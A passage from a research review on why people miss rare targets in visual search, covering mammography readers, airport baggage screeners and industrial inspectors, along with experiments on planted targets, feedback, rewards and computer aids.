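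A test can therefore understate how well people do their real work, partly because it may take away tools they normally use. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, note that the radiologists in the 2008 study had computer-aided diagnosis only in the clinic. They also mention an earlier comparison in which radiologists found more cancers in the clinic, where they had ultrasound and magnified images that the test left out.

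Soh and colleagues tried to remove such differences. Ten expert readers in Australia each read 200 mammograms that they had reported on in the previous five years. Most of the test sessions included the women's earlier mammograms for comparison, as in the clinic. This time, the readers tended to find more cancers in the test than in the clinic, though the difference was not statistically significant. On a combined measure of accuracy, every significant change in an individual reader was an improvement.

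How the researchers chose the images could explain this. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that he had found in the clinic and ten that he had missed but a colleague had caught, so his clinical detection rate on such a set was 50% however good he was. Suppose that a reader normally finds 80% of cancers, and that on a second reading he misses 10% of those he found the first time and finds 40% of those he missed. Over all cancers, these changes cancel out and he still finds 80%. But in a set with ten of each, he would now find nine and four, or 65%, without getting any better.

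Case selection can also make a reader seem to do worse in the test than in the clinic. If the set contained only cancers that this reader had found in the clinic, his detection rate would seem to fall from 100% in the clinic to 90% in the test. So if the sets in the 2008 study contained an unusually large share of cancers that the clinic had found, selection could explain part of the clinic's advantage.

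The data from Soh and colleagues also show that individual experts are inconsistent. When five other readers read one of the sets twice under identical conditions, agreement between their two readings was 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between the clinic and the test was almost as high, at 0.72 to 0.73, when earlier mammograms were available, and 0.69 when they were not. Much of the disagreement between the clinic and the test may therefore reflect the ordinary inconsistency of individual readers.

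Miglioretti and colleagues compared how 83 American radiologists performed on test sets with how they performed in clinical practice. The radiologists knew that the test sets contained extra cancers but not how many.

| | Cancers in the test | Who read the images in the clinic | Detection in the test compared with the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | 50% | the same group of radiologists | higher: 88% against 70% |
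| *The "laboratory" effect* | more than in screening | for some images, the same radiologist | overall performance worse |
| Soh and colleagues | up to 10% | the same reader | higher, but not significantly |
| Miglioretti and colleagues | 14% or 28% | mostly other radiologists | about equal: 72–83% against 73–83% |

The detection rate was much higher in the test than in practice only in the study with the highest prevalence, where half the cases showed cancer. Four studies that differ in so many ways can't establish that a test with fewer cancers would give a realistic detection rate. Even if a test's rate matched the rate in practice, two errors might have cancelled out. In the study by Miglioretti and colleagues, for example, the extra cancers could have made radiologists find a larger share, while the digitised films and ordinary computer screens made them find a smaller one.

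A test that gets the average wrong could still distinguish good radiologists from bad ones. Miglioretti and colleagues checked this by comparing radiologists' ranks on the test with their ranks in the clinic. Across all the tests, the correlation for detection was only 0.15 and not statistically significant. It was 0.46 for tests that had 15 cancers instead of 30 and in which more of the cancers were hard to see. On tests with 30 cancers, the ranks were practically unrelated.

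This suggests that a test is more informative when targets are rarer and harder to find, but the confidence interval for the higher correlation runs from 0.16 to 0.69. The clinical ranks were also unreliable. The radiologists in the main comparison had read an average of 26 mammograms with cancer in three years, and some had read ten. A radiologist who found the average 87% of 26 cancers could easily have a true detection rate ten points higher or lower. With so few cancers, it would be hard to predict who did best in the clinic, even with an excellent test.

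## Evidence from baggage screeners and industrial inspectors

Airport screeners and factory inspectors also seem more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, though the evidence is much better for screeners. Their tasks differ from a radiologist's. A radiologist reading mammograms looks mainly for one disease, while a screener looks for guns, knives, explosives and other prohibited items, and an inspector may see thousands of nearly identical parts.

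### Newly trained screeners

In baggage experiments that Wolfe's group published in 2007, untrained people missed 20% of the guns and knives when half the bags contained one, and 46% when only 2% did. Wolfe, Brunelli, Rubinstein and Horowitz (2013) looked for the same effect in 125 newly trained US airport screeners (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*). The test was part of their final training evaluation, so the screeners had good reason to try hard.

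The trainees searched five sets of simulated bags. At most 5% of the bags in the first three sets contained a threat, and the trainees got no feedback. In the fourth set, half the bags contained a threat and the trainees got full feedback. Threats were rare again in the fifth set. The trainees found a larger share of the threats in the fourth set than in the first three, so their training had not eliminated the effect.

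The trainees also did better in the fifth set than in the first three. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, describes this as sharper sight that carried over. But they had also become more willing to report a threat, which probably explains at least part of the improvement.

Everyone did the five sets in the same order, so the trainees had more practice by the fourth set, and feedback may have helped them as well. Practice is unlikely to explain the whole result, because practice alone would not normally make people more lenient. Still, the experiment is better evidence that trained screeners show the effect than of how large it is.

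### Working screeners

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger published an experiment in 2020 that allows a cleaner comparison. Buser describes it in detail in her doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023). The 71 participants all worked as screeners at a European airport and had two years' experience on average.

Each screener did a one-hour test twice, three to five weeks apart. Half the bags contained a gun, a knife or a homemade bomb in one session, and one in eight did in the other. Some screeners did the high-prevalence session first and others did it second. The researchers counted only images that appeared in both sessions, so differences in practice or image difficulty can't explain the result.

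When weapons were rarer, the screeners found a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. Judging from the test statistics, about three-quarters of the screeners found a smaller share in the low-prevalence session, and about nine in ten were stricter about reporting a weapon. These rough estimates assume that individual changes followed a bell curve. The screeners also spent less time on harmless bags when weapons were rare, as one would expect if their quitting threshold had fallen.

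As in the 2007 experiments, d′ was slightly higher when weapons were rare. Buser and her colleagues calculated that a slope of 0.65 (confidence interval 0.41 to 0.89) would remove the difference. This slope is close to the values of about 0.5 and 0.6 that researchers have found without changing the prevalence, so discriminability probably fell only a little, if at all.

The experimenters told the screeners how common weapons would be, but the effect still took time to develop. From the first 20 minutes to the second, false alarms rose when weapons were common and fell when they were rare, then held steady. Buser concludes that telling people the prevalence does not produce the full effect by itself. The announcement may have had some influence, since the screeners had seen many bags by the end of the first 20 minutes.

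Rarity may have a larger effect at real checkpoints than it did in this experiment. One bag in eight held a weapon, a far higher rate than at any checkpoint. The screeners also got feedback only on bags with a weapon, so they learned about their misses but not their false alarms, the reverse of what usually happens at a checkpoint.

### Long sessions and missed breaks

European rules allow screeners to inspect X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time. The limit probably comes from research on vigilance tasks, in which people often start to miss more signals after 15 to 20 minutes. If screeners tire as quickly, tiredness could cause some of the misses that researchers attribute to rarity.

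Buser and her colleagues tested this in the same experiment. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked for an hour without stopping. The breaks did not significantly affect detection or false alarms, and neither group's discriminability declined over the hour. The group without breaks reported more distress.

An hour's work therefore doesn't seem to make screeners much worse at recognising weapons. But the experiment was too small to detect a loss of a couple of percentage points, and an hour in which one bag in eight contains a weapon is probably less monotonous than an hour with no weapons.

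Meuter and Lacherez (2016) examined this under more realistic conditions, using four months of data from an Australian airport where software inserted pictures of weapons into images of real luggage. Over sessions of up to 30 minutes, the screeners' detection rate fell by about two percentage points, but only when they were handling more than 5.4 bags a minute. Data on false alarms were not available, so the fall may have occurred because screeners needed more evidence before flagging a bag, rather than because they became less able to see the weapons.

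Buser's thesis also includes a four-month field trial with 41 screeners at another airport. The researchers randomly assigned them to sessions of up to an hour or the usual 20 minutes. Detection again fell over time only when screeners had many images to inspect. But those in the long-session group could stop whenever they felt tired, which may have hidden some of the decline.

Over much longer sessions, screeners seem to become less willing to report a target. Ghylin and colleagues (2007) had them search simulated luggage for four hours. Between the first and fourth hours, detection, false alarms and response times all fell, while a measure of discriminability did not change significantly. This pattern resembles the low-prevalence effect, even though prevalence stayed the same. Anyone comparing a short session of common targets with a very long session of rare ones could therefore mistake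 some of the effect of time for an effect of rarity. Sessions of an hour or less are unlikely to cause much of this confusion.

Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues note in *Time on Task Effects During Interactive Visual Search* that airports are moving from flat X-ray images to three-dimensional scans, which screeners can rotate and enlarge. The screeners in Buser's laboratory test had only one flat view of each bag. Rotating the image may make a gun seen end-on easier to recognise, but it takes time, and a screener who expects to find nothing may not bother.

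### Items that almost never appear

Some prohibited items turn up fairly often at checkpoints. Passengers often forget to take out liquids and gels, but bombs are extremely rare. Finding the common items might help keep screeners alert to the rarer threats.

A second experiment in the 2005 paper by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner suggests that people miss rare targets even when targets in general are common. Half of the pictures contained a target, so observers had no reason to assume that a picture was probably empty, but some kinds of target were much rarer than others. Observers missed 11% of the targets that appeared in 44% of the pictures, 25% of those that appeared in 10%, and 52% of those that appeared in 1%.

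Mitroff and Biggs studied even rarer items using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for prohibited items in luggage. Laboratory studies of such items can't collect enough searches, but the game provided about 200 million, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports that players were extremely bad at finding the rarest items. Detection followed a logarithmic curve, dropping by the same number of percentage points each time an item became ten times rarer. The drop is the same when an item's frequency falls from 10% to 1% as when it falls from 1% to 0.1%.

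The shape of the curve matters because most laboratory studies don't test prevalence below 1% or 2%. In the pooled studies, the criterion shifted roughly in proportion to the difference in prevalence, so going from 2% to 0.3% would hardly change it. On a logarithmic curve, that same step lowers the detection rate by more than half as much as the drop from 50% to 2%. The pooled studies' result concerns the criterion and the game's concerns the detection rate, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the game still gives good reason not to assume that the effect levels off below the prevalence tested in the laboratory.

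The three detection rates from the 2005 experiment happen to lie close to such a curve, falling about 25 percentage points for each tenfold drop in frequency. If the curve continued, observers would find about 23% of targets that appeared in 0.1% of the pictures. It would reach zero just above 0.01%, so it must flatten out somewhere, unless people never find targets that rare. Three data points are too few to show where, so the calculation only illustrates how bad detection might become.

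### What a phone game can show

In the game, a curve based on item frequency accounts for about 92% of the variation in how often players found each item (an adjusted R² of 0.92). But the researchers compared different items rather than the same item at different frequencies. If the rare items were also smaller, harder to recognise or more likely to appear in crowded bags, some of the apparent effect of rarity would be due to difficulty.

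The close fit eases this worry only a little. If items had differed greatly in difficulty in ways unrelated to how common they were, their detection rates would have scattered more widely around the curve. But the fit could be just as good if the rarest items tended to be the hardest. An experimenter could settle the question by making a common item rare and a rare one common, as Buser and her colleagues did with whole sets of bags.

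Unfamiliarity is another possible cause. Someone who has searched 1,000 bags has a 61% chance of never having seen an item that appears in 0.05% of them. When she does encounter it, she may look straight at it without realising that it is prohibited. Professional screeners can study rare weapons in training, which should reduce the problem but won't eliminate it, because the list of prohibited items is long and changes as new threats emerge.

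According to Medical Xpress (2013), Mitroff considers the research important because it explores how people overlook rare objects however hard they look and however critical it is to find them. The game can't establish this, because players have little to lose by missing a simulated bomb on their phones, and many probably play while doing something else. The game also doesn't test whether professionals report doubtful objects more readily because a miss could be a disaster.

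Mitroff also said that his team had replicated the effect several times and had collected about 1.5 billion searches. This makes chance an implausible explanation, but more searches in the same game can't remove problems caused by the game. The US Transportation Security Administration, which is responsible for airport screening, backed a project to adapt the game for its officers and supplement their data with data from the public. If officers and players searched the same bags, researchers could see whether professionals' detection falls as steeply as players' when targets are rare.

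The game is therefore strong evidence that people can become very bad at finding things they almost never see, though it is a poor basis for estimating the detection rate at a checkpoint.

### Defects in factories

Industrial researchers were studying this problem long before the tool-search experiment. Later work often traces this research to Harris's *Effect of Defect Rate on Inspection Accuracy* (1968) and Fox and Haslegrave's *Industrial Inspection Efficiency and the Probability of a Defect Occurring* (1969). By 1976, Embrey had applied signal detection theory to industrial inspection in a doctoral thesis, with experiments in industry and the laboratory.

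The low-prevalence effect limits how many more defects a factory can catch by inspecting everything twice. *Pairing human and machine vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) describes a "fault rate effect", in which inspectors detect a smaller share of defects at each successive inspection. The first inspector removes many of the defective parts, so the second sees a lower defect rate and may demand more evidence before rejecting a part.

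But another reason to expect such a decline is that the first inspector removes mostly the obvious defects, which leaves the second with a harder set. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 parts are defective, and that half of the defects are easy to see and half are hard. Every inspector finds 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones, however rare they are, and never rejects a good part.

| Inspection | Share of parts that are defective | Defective parts present | Defective parts found | Detection rate |
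|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Second | 2.2% | 20 | 13.8 | 69% |
| Third | 0.7% | 6.3 | 4.1 | 66% |

The detection rate falls from 80% to 66% even though rarity doesn't affect these imaginary inspectors. Repeated inspection of a single batch can't separate the two causes. To measure the effect of rarity, an experimenter would have to put the same defective parts into batches with different numbers of good ones.

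Rarer defects do not necessarily lead to more misses. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* describes seven studies with similar results for different products and identifies working speed as one of the main influences on accuracy. Defects can take up an inspector's time. Someone removing a bad orange from a conveyor belt by hand has less time to look at the ones rolling past, so a crate with fewer bad oranges might be easier to sort well.

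In *The effect of the incidence of defect on orange inspection time*, Pasternak, Lidror and Engel (1989) used 188 sorting tests in an industrial experiment to estimate how inspection time and the share of blemished fruit together affect performance. Whether a falling defect rate helps or hurts on such a line should depend on how long each reject takes and whether the sorter controls the belt's speed.

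### Parts for nuclear weapons

In a 2012 report, Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed research on inspection dating back to the 1950s. She found that error rates of 20% to 30% were common, and that inspectors overlooked defects more often than they rejected good parts. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) summarises that review and describes an experiment testing whether people who inspect weapons parts make fewer errors.

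The inspectors examined 100 small foil tabs from components that are critical for both detonation and safety. They looked for eight kinds of flaw, including creases, tears, fingerprints and misplaced foil. Some flaws were a matter of degree. For example, a small fold was acceptable but a larger one was not. For each tab, the inspectors decided whether it was defective and rated their confidence. They then examined 40 tabs that an earlier inspector had judged with low or medium confidence, which tested whether a second look at doubtful cases would help.

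*Visual inspection reliability for precision manufactured parts* (See, 2015) reports that 82 inspectors rejected 85% of the defective parts but also 35% of the acceptable ones. A second look was not an effective way to improve accuracy. Assuming bell curves of equal width, these rejection rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.4 and a criterion of about −0.3. The negative criterion means that the inspectors rejected parts more readily than a neutral searcher would.

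Rejecting so many good parts makes sense if the inspectors regarded a defective part in a nuclear weapon as far worse than a wasted piece of foil, but it would be expensive in ordinary production. If 1% of parts were defective, inspectors with these error rates would reject about 355 parts in every 1,000, of which only eight or nine would be defective. A manager who saw so many good parts scrapped would probably press them to reject fewer, and they would then miss more defects.

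The experiment did not vary the defect rate, so it can't show whether these inspectors would miss more when defects are rare. In See's preliminary results, accuracy ranged from about 10% for some kinds of flaw to about 90% for others, so an inspector might do respectably overall and still miss nearly all examples of one flaw. Each kind is also rarer than defects as a whole. If 1% of the tabs were defective and the eight flaws were equally common, each would appear on only one tab in 800.

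### Differences between the trades

The three kinds of work put different pressures on the people who do them.

| | Airport baggage | Radiology | Factory inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | often 3–5 seconds | often 30–90 seconds per X-ray image | varies widely; about a minute for a foil tab |
| Kinds of target | a long list that changes | one disease with several signs, or many diseases | often a fixed list |
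| How a miss may come to light | an attack or an undercover test, otherwise hardly ever | symptoms or a later image, sometimes after years | a later test, a failure in use or a customer's complaint |
| Cost of a false alarm | a second search of the bag | further tests and worry for a healthy patient | a wasted or reworked part, perhaps a stopped production line |

Short inspection times should make searchers more likely to quit early or press a key carelessly, and long lists of targets should make them more likely to overlook an unusual one. Feedback and the consequences of errors should mostly affect the criterion. An inspector whose false alarms stop a production line, and who never hears about the defects that customers find, has good reason to become strict and report only clear defects. The inspectors of foil tabs, for whom a miss could be catastrophic, were instead willing to report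 defects on weaker evidence.

Factories can also estimate how many defects their inspectors miss in ordinary work by having two inspectors examine the same batch independently. This would be harder at a checkpoint with passengers waiting. Suppose the first inspector finds 40 defective parts, the second finds 36, and 30 of these are the same parts. The second inspector found 30 of the first one's 40, or 75%. If she also found 75% of all the defective parts, the batch contained about 48. The two inspectors found 46 between them, so they missed about two.

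This method requires no planted defects, so the inspectors keep their usual expectations about how rare defects are. But the estimate assumes that a defective part that one inspector misses is no harder than average for the other to spot. If both tend to overlook the same subtle flaws, their results will overlap a good deal, and the factory will greatly underestimate how many defects it misses.

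## Planted targets and other attempts to reduce misses

If people miss rare targets partly because they expect so few, one remedy is to show them more. A tester can plant targets in a searcher's ordinary work and record how many of them she finds. This measurement is complicated by the fact that planting targets may itself make her miss fewer.

### A burst of common weapons

Wolfe's group tested planted weapons in Experiment 7 of their 2007 baggage study. In the ordinary bags, weapons were rare and searchers got no feedback. Halfway through, searchers saw a short burst of bags, half of which held a weapon. After each answer in the burst, the image stayed on the screen with a red circle around any weapon, and the searcher saw a message praising her for finding it or saying she had missed it. Then the ordinary bags resumed.

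The burst reduced the share of rare weapons that people missed, even though it used different guns and knives from those in the ordinary bags. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes it as the only manipulation in the study that helped people find more rare targets. But false alarms also rose, so the burst probably made people more willing to report a weapon without making them better at recognising weapons.

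Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how rare the targets are. Suppose a screener has a d′ of 2.5 and her criterion drops from 1 to 0.6 after a burst. Her detection rate rises from 60% to 74%, and her false alarm rate from 1.2% to 3.2%. For each extra target she finds, she raises about seven more false alarms at 2% prevalence, 28 at 0.5% and 140 at 0.1%. An airport might accept searching 140 more bags to find one more bomb, but a breast screening service would have to think harder about calling back 28 healthy women for each extra cancer it finds.

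### Planting targets one at a time

A burst interrupts the searcher's real work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker and colleagues tested whether single planted targets, scattered through the work, would work as well. They analyzed data from 102 students, who looked for a T among lopsided Ls in displays of 12 shapes. In one block, each student searched 250 displays without feedback, 10% of which held a T. In another, each searched 250 more such displays, plus 50 extra displays that came with feedback. For about half of the students, the extra displays came in a burst in the middle of the block, and half of those displays held a T. For the rest, the extra displays appeared at random points in the block, and all of them held a T.

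The researchers counted only the ordinary displays, where students found more of the Ts when the block included extra displays. They found no difference in benefit between bursts and scattered targets, but the comparison slightly disadvantages bursts because half of the ordinary displays came before the burst and could not have benefited from it. Students also took 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76 to answer "absent" correctly, which suggests that they gave up slightly later.

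Unlike in the baggage experiment, false alarms did not rise. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that planting made people better at telling targets from non-targets. But they acknowledge that false alarms, which stayed below 2.2% in every condition, were too rare to calculate d′ or c. When people hardly ever mistake an L for a T, a more lenient criterion is hard to detect from false alarms. With harder images, planting could well increase false alarms again.

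The next experiment tested whether planting one kind of target helps people find another. The 160 students looked for a T or an O among Ls and Qs, and each kind of target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers again planted 50 targets with feedback, but varied the mix of Ts and Os.

| Share of the planted targets that were of this kind | Average gain in detecting it, in standard deviations |
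|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 20% | 0.25 (borderline) |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

Students who saw only planted Ts got no better at finding Os, and vice versa. If this holds for luggage, a screener who keeps seeing planted pistols may be no more likely to notice explosives. However, Becker and colleagues made the letters as different as they could. Real weapons might share enough features, or screeners might associate them closely enough, that planting one kind would help somewhat with finding others.

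Eye movements in a third experiment suggest why the benefit was so narrow. In it, 32 students searched 24 shapes at a time, and 80% of the planted targets were of one kind. Planting raised detection from 68% to 76%. Most of the gain came from targets that students would otherwise never have looked at. The share of targets missed this way fell from 18% to 12.5%, while the share that students looked at and rejected did not change reliably. Yet on displays without a target, students inspected about 16 or 17 shapes, no more than before. Instead, they looked first at the shapes that resembled the more common planted target.

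The fourth experiment tested whether planting works because of the feedback or because it makes targets seem more common. Again 80% of the planted targets were of one kind, but only some of the 81 students got feedback on them. For the others, planted displays looked like ordinary ones. Detection of the more commonly planted letter rose from 71% to 79% across the two groups, and the gain did not depend reliably on feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mostly by making targets seem more common.

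They still recommend feedback, partly because students without it missed about 30% of the planted targets, and a target that nobody notices can't make targets seem more common. They also report that planting helped with the less common kind only when students got feedback. That finding is shaky because its p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.08.

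The four experiments are good evidence that planting helps people find rare targets that resemble the planted ones. But none of them included blocks in which ordinary targets were common, so they can't show how much planting reduces the difference in miss rates between rare and common targets.

### Fictitious weapons in real bags

Airports already plant targets on a large scale. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun, bomb or other weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. The screener judges the image as usual, and if she reports the weapon, she immediately gets a message that it was fictitious. The software records how many inserted weapons each screener finds, and in the United States a screener whose monthly result falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

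The system's main purposes are training and monitoring, but it may also help screeners find real weapons. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted it compared with airports that didn't. Screeners also said it made their work more engaging. They may have improved because weapons seemed more common, because they got more practice or because they were less bored.

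Outsiders can't check how closely a screener's recorded rate matches her rate for real weapons, since the performance data are classified. Even the airports would struggle to find out, because they don't know how many real weapons their screeners miss. But the two rates could differ in several ways.

The recorded rate depends on which weapons the software inserts. Suppose a screener finds 90% of guns and knives but only 50% of bombs. If bombs make up a tenth of the inserted images, her recorded rate is 86%, even though she misses half the bombs. A real smuggler may also hide a weapon more cleverly than software does. And a record of inserted weapons leaves out false alarms, so a screener could improve her score just by sending more bags for a search. The Australian airport data that Meuter and Lacherez used also left out false alarms.

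### What the recorded rate describes

The inserted weapons also change how often the screener sees a weapon. If the software puts a weapon into one bag in 100, while one bag in 100,000 holds a real one, she sees 1,000 fictitious weapons for every real one. Her sense of how common weapons are then comes almost entirely from the software.

As long as a screener can't tell inserted weapons from real ones, any extra readiness to report a pistol should also help her catch a real one. Her recorded detection rate can then be a fair measure of her work while the software is inserting weapons. It doesn't measure how well she would do with the software off, or how well screeners do at an airport that never had it.

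Going by the fourth experiment with letters, if a manager measured a detection rate of 79% and then stopped planting targets, that figure would be off by about eight percentage points.

A tester who wants to know how people perform when no targets are planted has to plant so few that nobody's expectations change. That is hard when real targets are very rare. If 0.3% of mammograms show cancer, and planted cases may raise that by at most a tenth, the tester can add only three cancers per 10,000 mammograms. Collecting 100 readings of planted cancers would then take about 330,000 mammograms, or 27 years of work for one radiologist reading 50 a day. A large department could split the readings among many radiologists, but would learn almost nothing about any one of them. Evans and colleagues roughly tripled the prevalence of cancer in their clinic experiment. If that made the radiologists expect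 more cancers, they would have missed an even larger share in their usual work than the 30% they missed in the experiment.

### Making people search for longer

Attempts to prevent early quitting by slowing people down have a poor record. When Wolfe's group made people wait before they could answer, the low-prevalence effect persisted. Someone who has already decided that nothing is there can spend the delay just waiting. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, split each display in two and showed the second half of the items one second after the first. This also failed to counteract the effect, whether the halves appeared in different places or intermixed. Two other groups used eye trackers to show people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, but this did not make them search more thoroughly.

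Taking away the "absent" button is a more promising idea. In two recent experiments, each with 40 students, half of the participants searched for a T among Ls in the usual way. The other half pressed a button only if they saw a T, and otherwise the display disappeared by itself.

| Share of targets missed | 50% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, "present" and "absent" buttons | 9.0% | 31.5% |
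| First experiment, "present" button only | 15.2% | 24.8% |
| Second experiment, "present" and "absent" buttons | 15.5% | 30.7% |
| Second experiment, "present" button only | 3.3% | 11.5% |

In the first experiment, the gap in miss rates between rare and common targets shrank from 22.5 percentage points to 9.6, but about half of that reduction came from people doing worse with common targets. The displays lasted only 2 to 2.9 seconds, which was too short for some people. The second experiment set the display time for each student, starting from how long that student had taken to answer "absent" in a practice session. In this experiment, people with one button missed far fewer targets, both rare and common.

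The people with one button also had much more time. Their displays stayed up for at least 3.4 seconds on average if they saw nothing, while students with two buttons took 1.9 seconds to answer "absent" when targets were rare. The session with rare targets took 57 minutes instead of 37. The experiment can't separate the effect of the missing button from that of the extra time. It also isn't clear that the low-prevalence effect got smaller. The gap between the miss rates for rare and common targets fell from 15 percentage points to 8, but rarity more than tripled the miss rate of people with one button and only doubled it for people with two. For an airport or a hospital, the fall in the miss rate for rare targets from 31% to 11.5% matters more than whether the effect itself shrank.

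### False feedback, appeals and rewards

Other remedies make people more willing to report a target. Schwark and colleagues did this with false feedback. After 20% of their correct "absent" answers, participants read that they had missed a target. At 10% prevalence, that would add 18 imaginary targets to the ten real ones in every 100 displays. But participants also won and lost points for their answers, which may have contributed to the result.

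Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tested false feedback without the points. Their participants had no medical training and looked through 500 mammograms, 20 of which had a cancer added. After each block, one group read that most people missed 20% of the cancers but that they themselves were missing around 40%. This group missed fewer cancers than a group given no feedback, and took longer to pass healthy images. They also raised more false alarms, and their d′ did not change reliably. A third group read that they were doing slightly better than average, and performed much like the no-feedback group.

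In a second experiment, people read that they were making too many mistakes of both kinds. They raised more false alarms but did not reliably miss fewer cancers. Using false feedback at work would also mean lying to staff, who would probably stop believing it once they found out.

Honest appeals are easier to defend, but their results are inconsistent. Kunar and colleagues had people read why finding rare targets matters, then sign a pledge to search as well as they could. Those who signed missed fewer Ts among Ls, but signing made no difference to people searching mammograms. A text about the dangers of missing a cancer did help with mammograms, without a detectable rise in false alarms. Kunar and colleagues suggest that medical images may already motivate people as much as a pledge does. With only 20 people in each group, chance may also explain part of the pattern.

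All of these experiments used a prevalence of 4%, so they don't show that motivation works better when targets are rare. It may help people find targets whether they are rare or common. Miyazaki found this pattern in 2015, when people who were filmed as they searched found more targets overall but rarity still had the same effect.

One way to try to reduce misses is to offer larger rewards for finding rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) had people look for three targets of different frequency under a time limit, for points that counted towards a £25 lottery. When rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer than when all targets earned the same. Frequency still had a stronger influence than reward, at least with stakes this small. In earlier work, Navalpakkam and colleagues found that rewards could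 restore the detection of rare targets, but Won and Leber, and Clark and Gilchrist, reported contradictory results. Any workplace that paid for finds would also have to penalise false alarms, or people would have an incentive to report anything that looked faintly suspicious.

### Asking for the likeliest candidate

In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* (2022), Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not the target was present. Across three experiments with about 40 adults each, rarity strongly increased misses under the usual instructions, but the researchers detected no such effect when people picked the most similar item.

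In this task searchers can't give up and answer "absent", and they don't have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. But they pick something in every display, so an airport screener would point to an object in every bag, and somebody would still have to decide which of those objects were weapons.

Gillies and Kosovicheva added the yes-or-no decision in 2025. People first picked the item most similar to the target and then said whether it was a target. The low-prevalence effect returned in the second answer. People may have picked the right item and then rejected it, or they may have picked less carefully because they knew they could still say no. Either way, the benefit seems to depend on never having to say whether a target is present, and screeners and radiologists do have to say that.

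### A second reader, or a machine

Researchers disagree about whether using two searchers instead of one reduces the low-prevalence effect. In 2021, Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips found that pairs missed fewer cancers than single readers in a laboratory mammogram task. Wolfe's group had also tested pairs in 2007. Becker and colleagues count that result as a failure, while Kunar and colleagues count it as a success.

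Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as reducing the effect. Suppose one reader misses 10% of common targets and 40% of rare ones. If two such readers miss targets independently, and either can raise the alarm, together they miss 1% of common targets and 16% of rare ones. The gap between the two miss rates halves, from 30 percentage points to 15, but the ratio between them rises from 4 to 16. Real pairs would do worse, because both readers tend to overlook the same faint targets. They would also raise up to twice as many false alarms as one reader and cost about twice as much.

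Two people can also divide the targets between them. Menneer and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different type than when everyone looked for every type.

Computer aids, which mark suspicious places in an image, cost less than a second person. But they also make targets more common in the marked images and rarer in the unmarked ones. Suppose an aid marks 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy mammograms, and 50 women in 10,000 have cancer. It marks the images of 1,040 women, of whom 45 have cancer, or about one in 23. Among the other 8,960, only five have cancer, or about one in 1,800. A radiologist who trusts the aid will expect almost nothing in the unmarked images, so she may be even more likely to miss the five cancers it didn't mark than she would be without the aid.

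Marks in the wrong place may cause misses too. In one experiment with a difficult search task, a red circle marked a possible target location. When the circle was usually right, people tended to give up early on displays where it was wrong, and they missed more targets. A circle that was often wrong did not have this effect, presumably because people had learned to ignore it. Because people search less for themselves when an aid is better, testing the aid alone can't show how many targets they will find with its help.

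### Choosing better searchers

Since it is so hard to improve people's searching, employers could instead look for people who are already good at it. Searchers vary widely in ability. When Schwark, Sandry and Dolgov tested 40 people on rare targets, eight found all of them and three found none. Age may help, since one study found a smaller low-prevalence effect in older adults, who searched longer before giving up.

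Peltier and Becker tried to predict which searchers would do well with rare targets. They tested 141 students on a search for a T among 24 shapes at 10% and 50% prevalence, and gave them short tests of memory, attention and personality. Five measures together accounted for more than half of the differences in performance with rare targets: visual working memory, control of attention, vigilance, introversion and performance with common targets. Performance with common targets accounted for 45% of the differences by itself (a correlation of 0.67).

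People who performed better with rare targets also tended to take longer to answer "absent" (the correlation was 0.79). An employer who picked the best searchers would therefore also be picking people who spend longer on each empty bag.

The correlation of 0.67 means that the test with common targets gave a fair idea of which students did better with rare ones, though it overstated how well they did. Their average score, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, was 56% when targets were common and 40% when they were rare. The true relationship may be stronger, because each score rests on only 27 targets. Among the radiologists Miglioretti and colleagues studied, test scores were a much poorer guide to who found the most cancers in the clinic. But the students searched for the same letter in the same kind of display both times, whereas the radiologists' test differed from their clinical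 work in its images, equipment and consequences.

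## Do people perform better when they know they are being tested?

A searcher may know more about a test case than about her ordinary work. She may know that it is a test, that it contains a target, or what kind of target to look for. Each of these can improve her score for a different reason.

A searcher who knows she is being tested may try harder. If she knows what kind of target to expect, she can look in the right places, and if she knows that a target is present, she only has to decide where it is. An ideal searcher with a d′ of 2.5 finds only 28% of targets at 1% prevalence if misses and false alarms count equally. With the same d′, she would be right about 96% of the time if she only had to say which of two bags held a weapon.

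The word "blind" hides these differences, because people use it for a lack of any of these kinds of knowledge. In laboratory testing, it usually means that the analyst doesn't know that a sample is a test. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (2025) describes a test in which veterinary laboratories had to identify an unknown poison. In the usual terminology this test was "open", because the laboratories knew that it was a test, even though they didn't know what the samples contained. In a "blind verification" in a firearms laboratory, a second examiner can't see the first one's conclusion, but she may know that she is doing a blind verification.

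The table separates the three kinds of knowledge in the situations that matter here.

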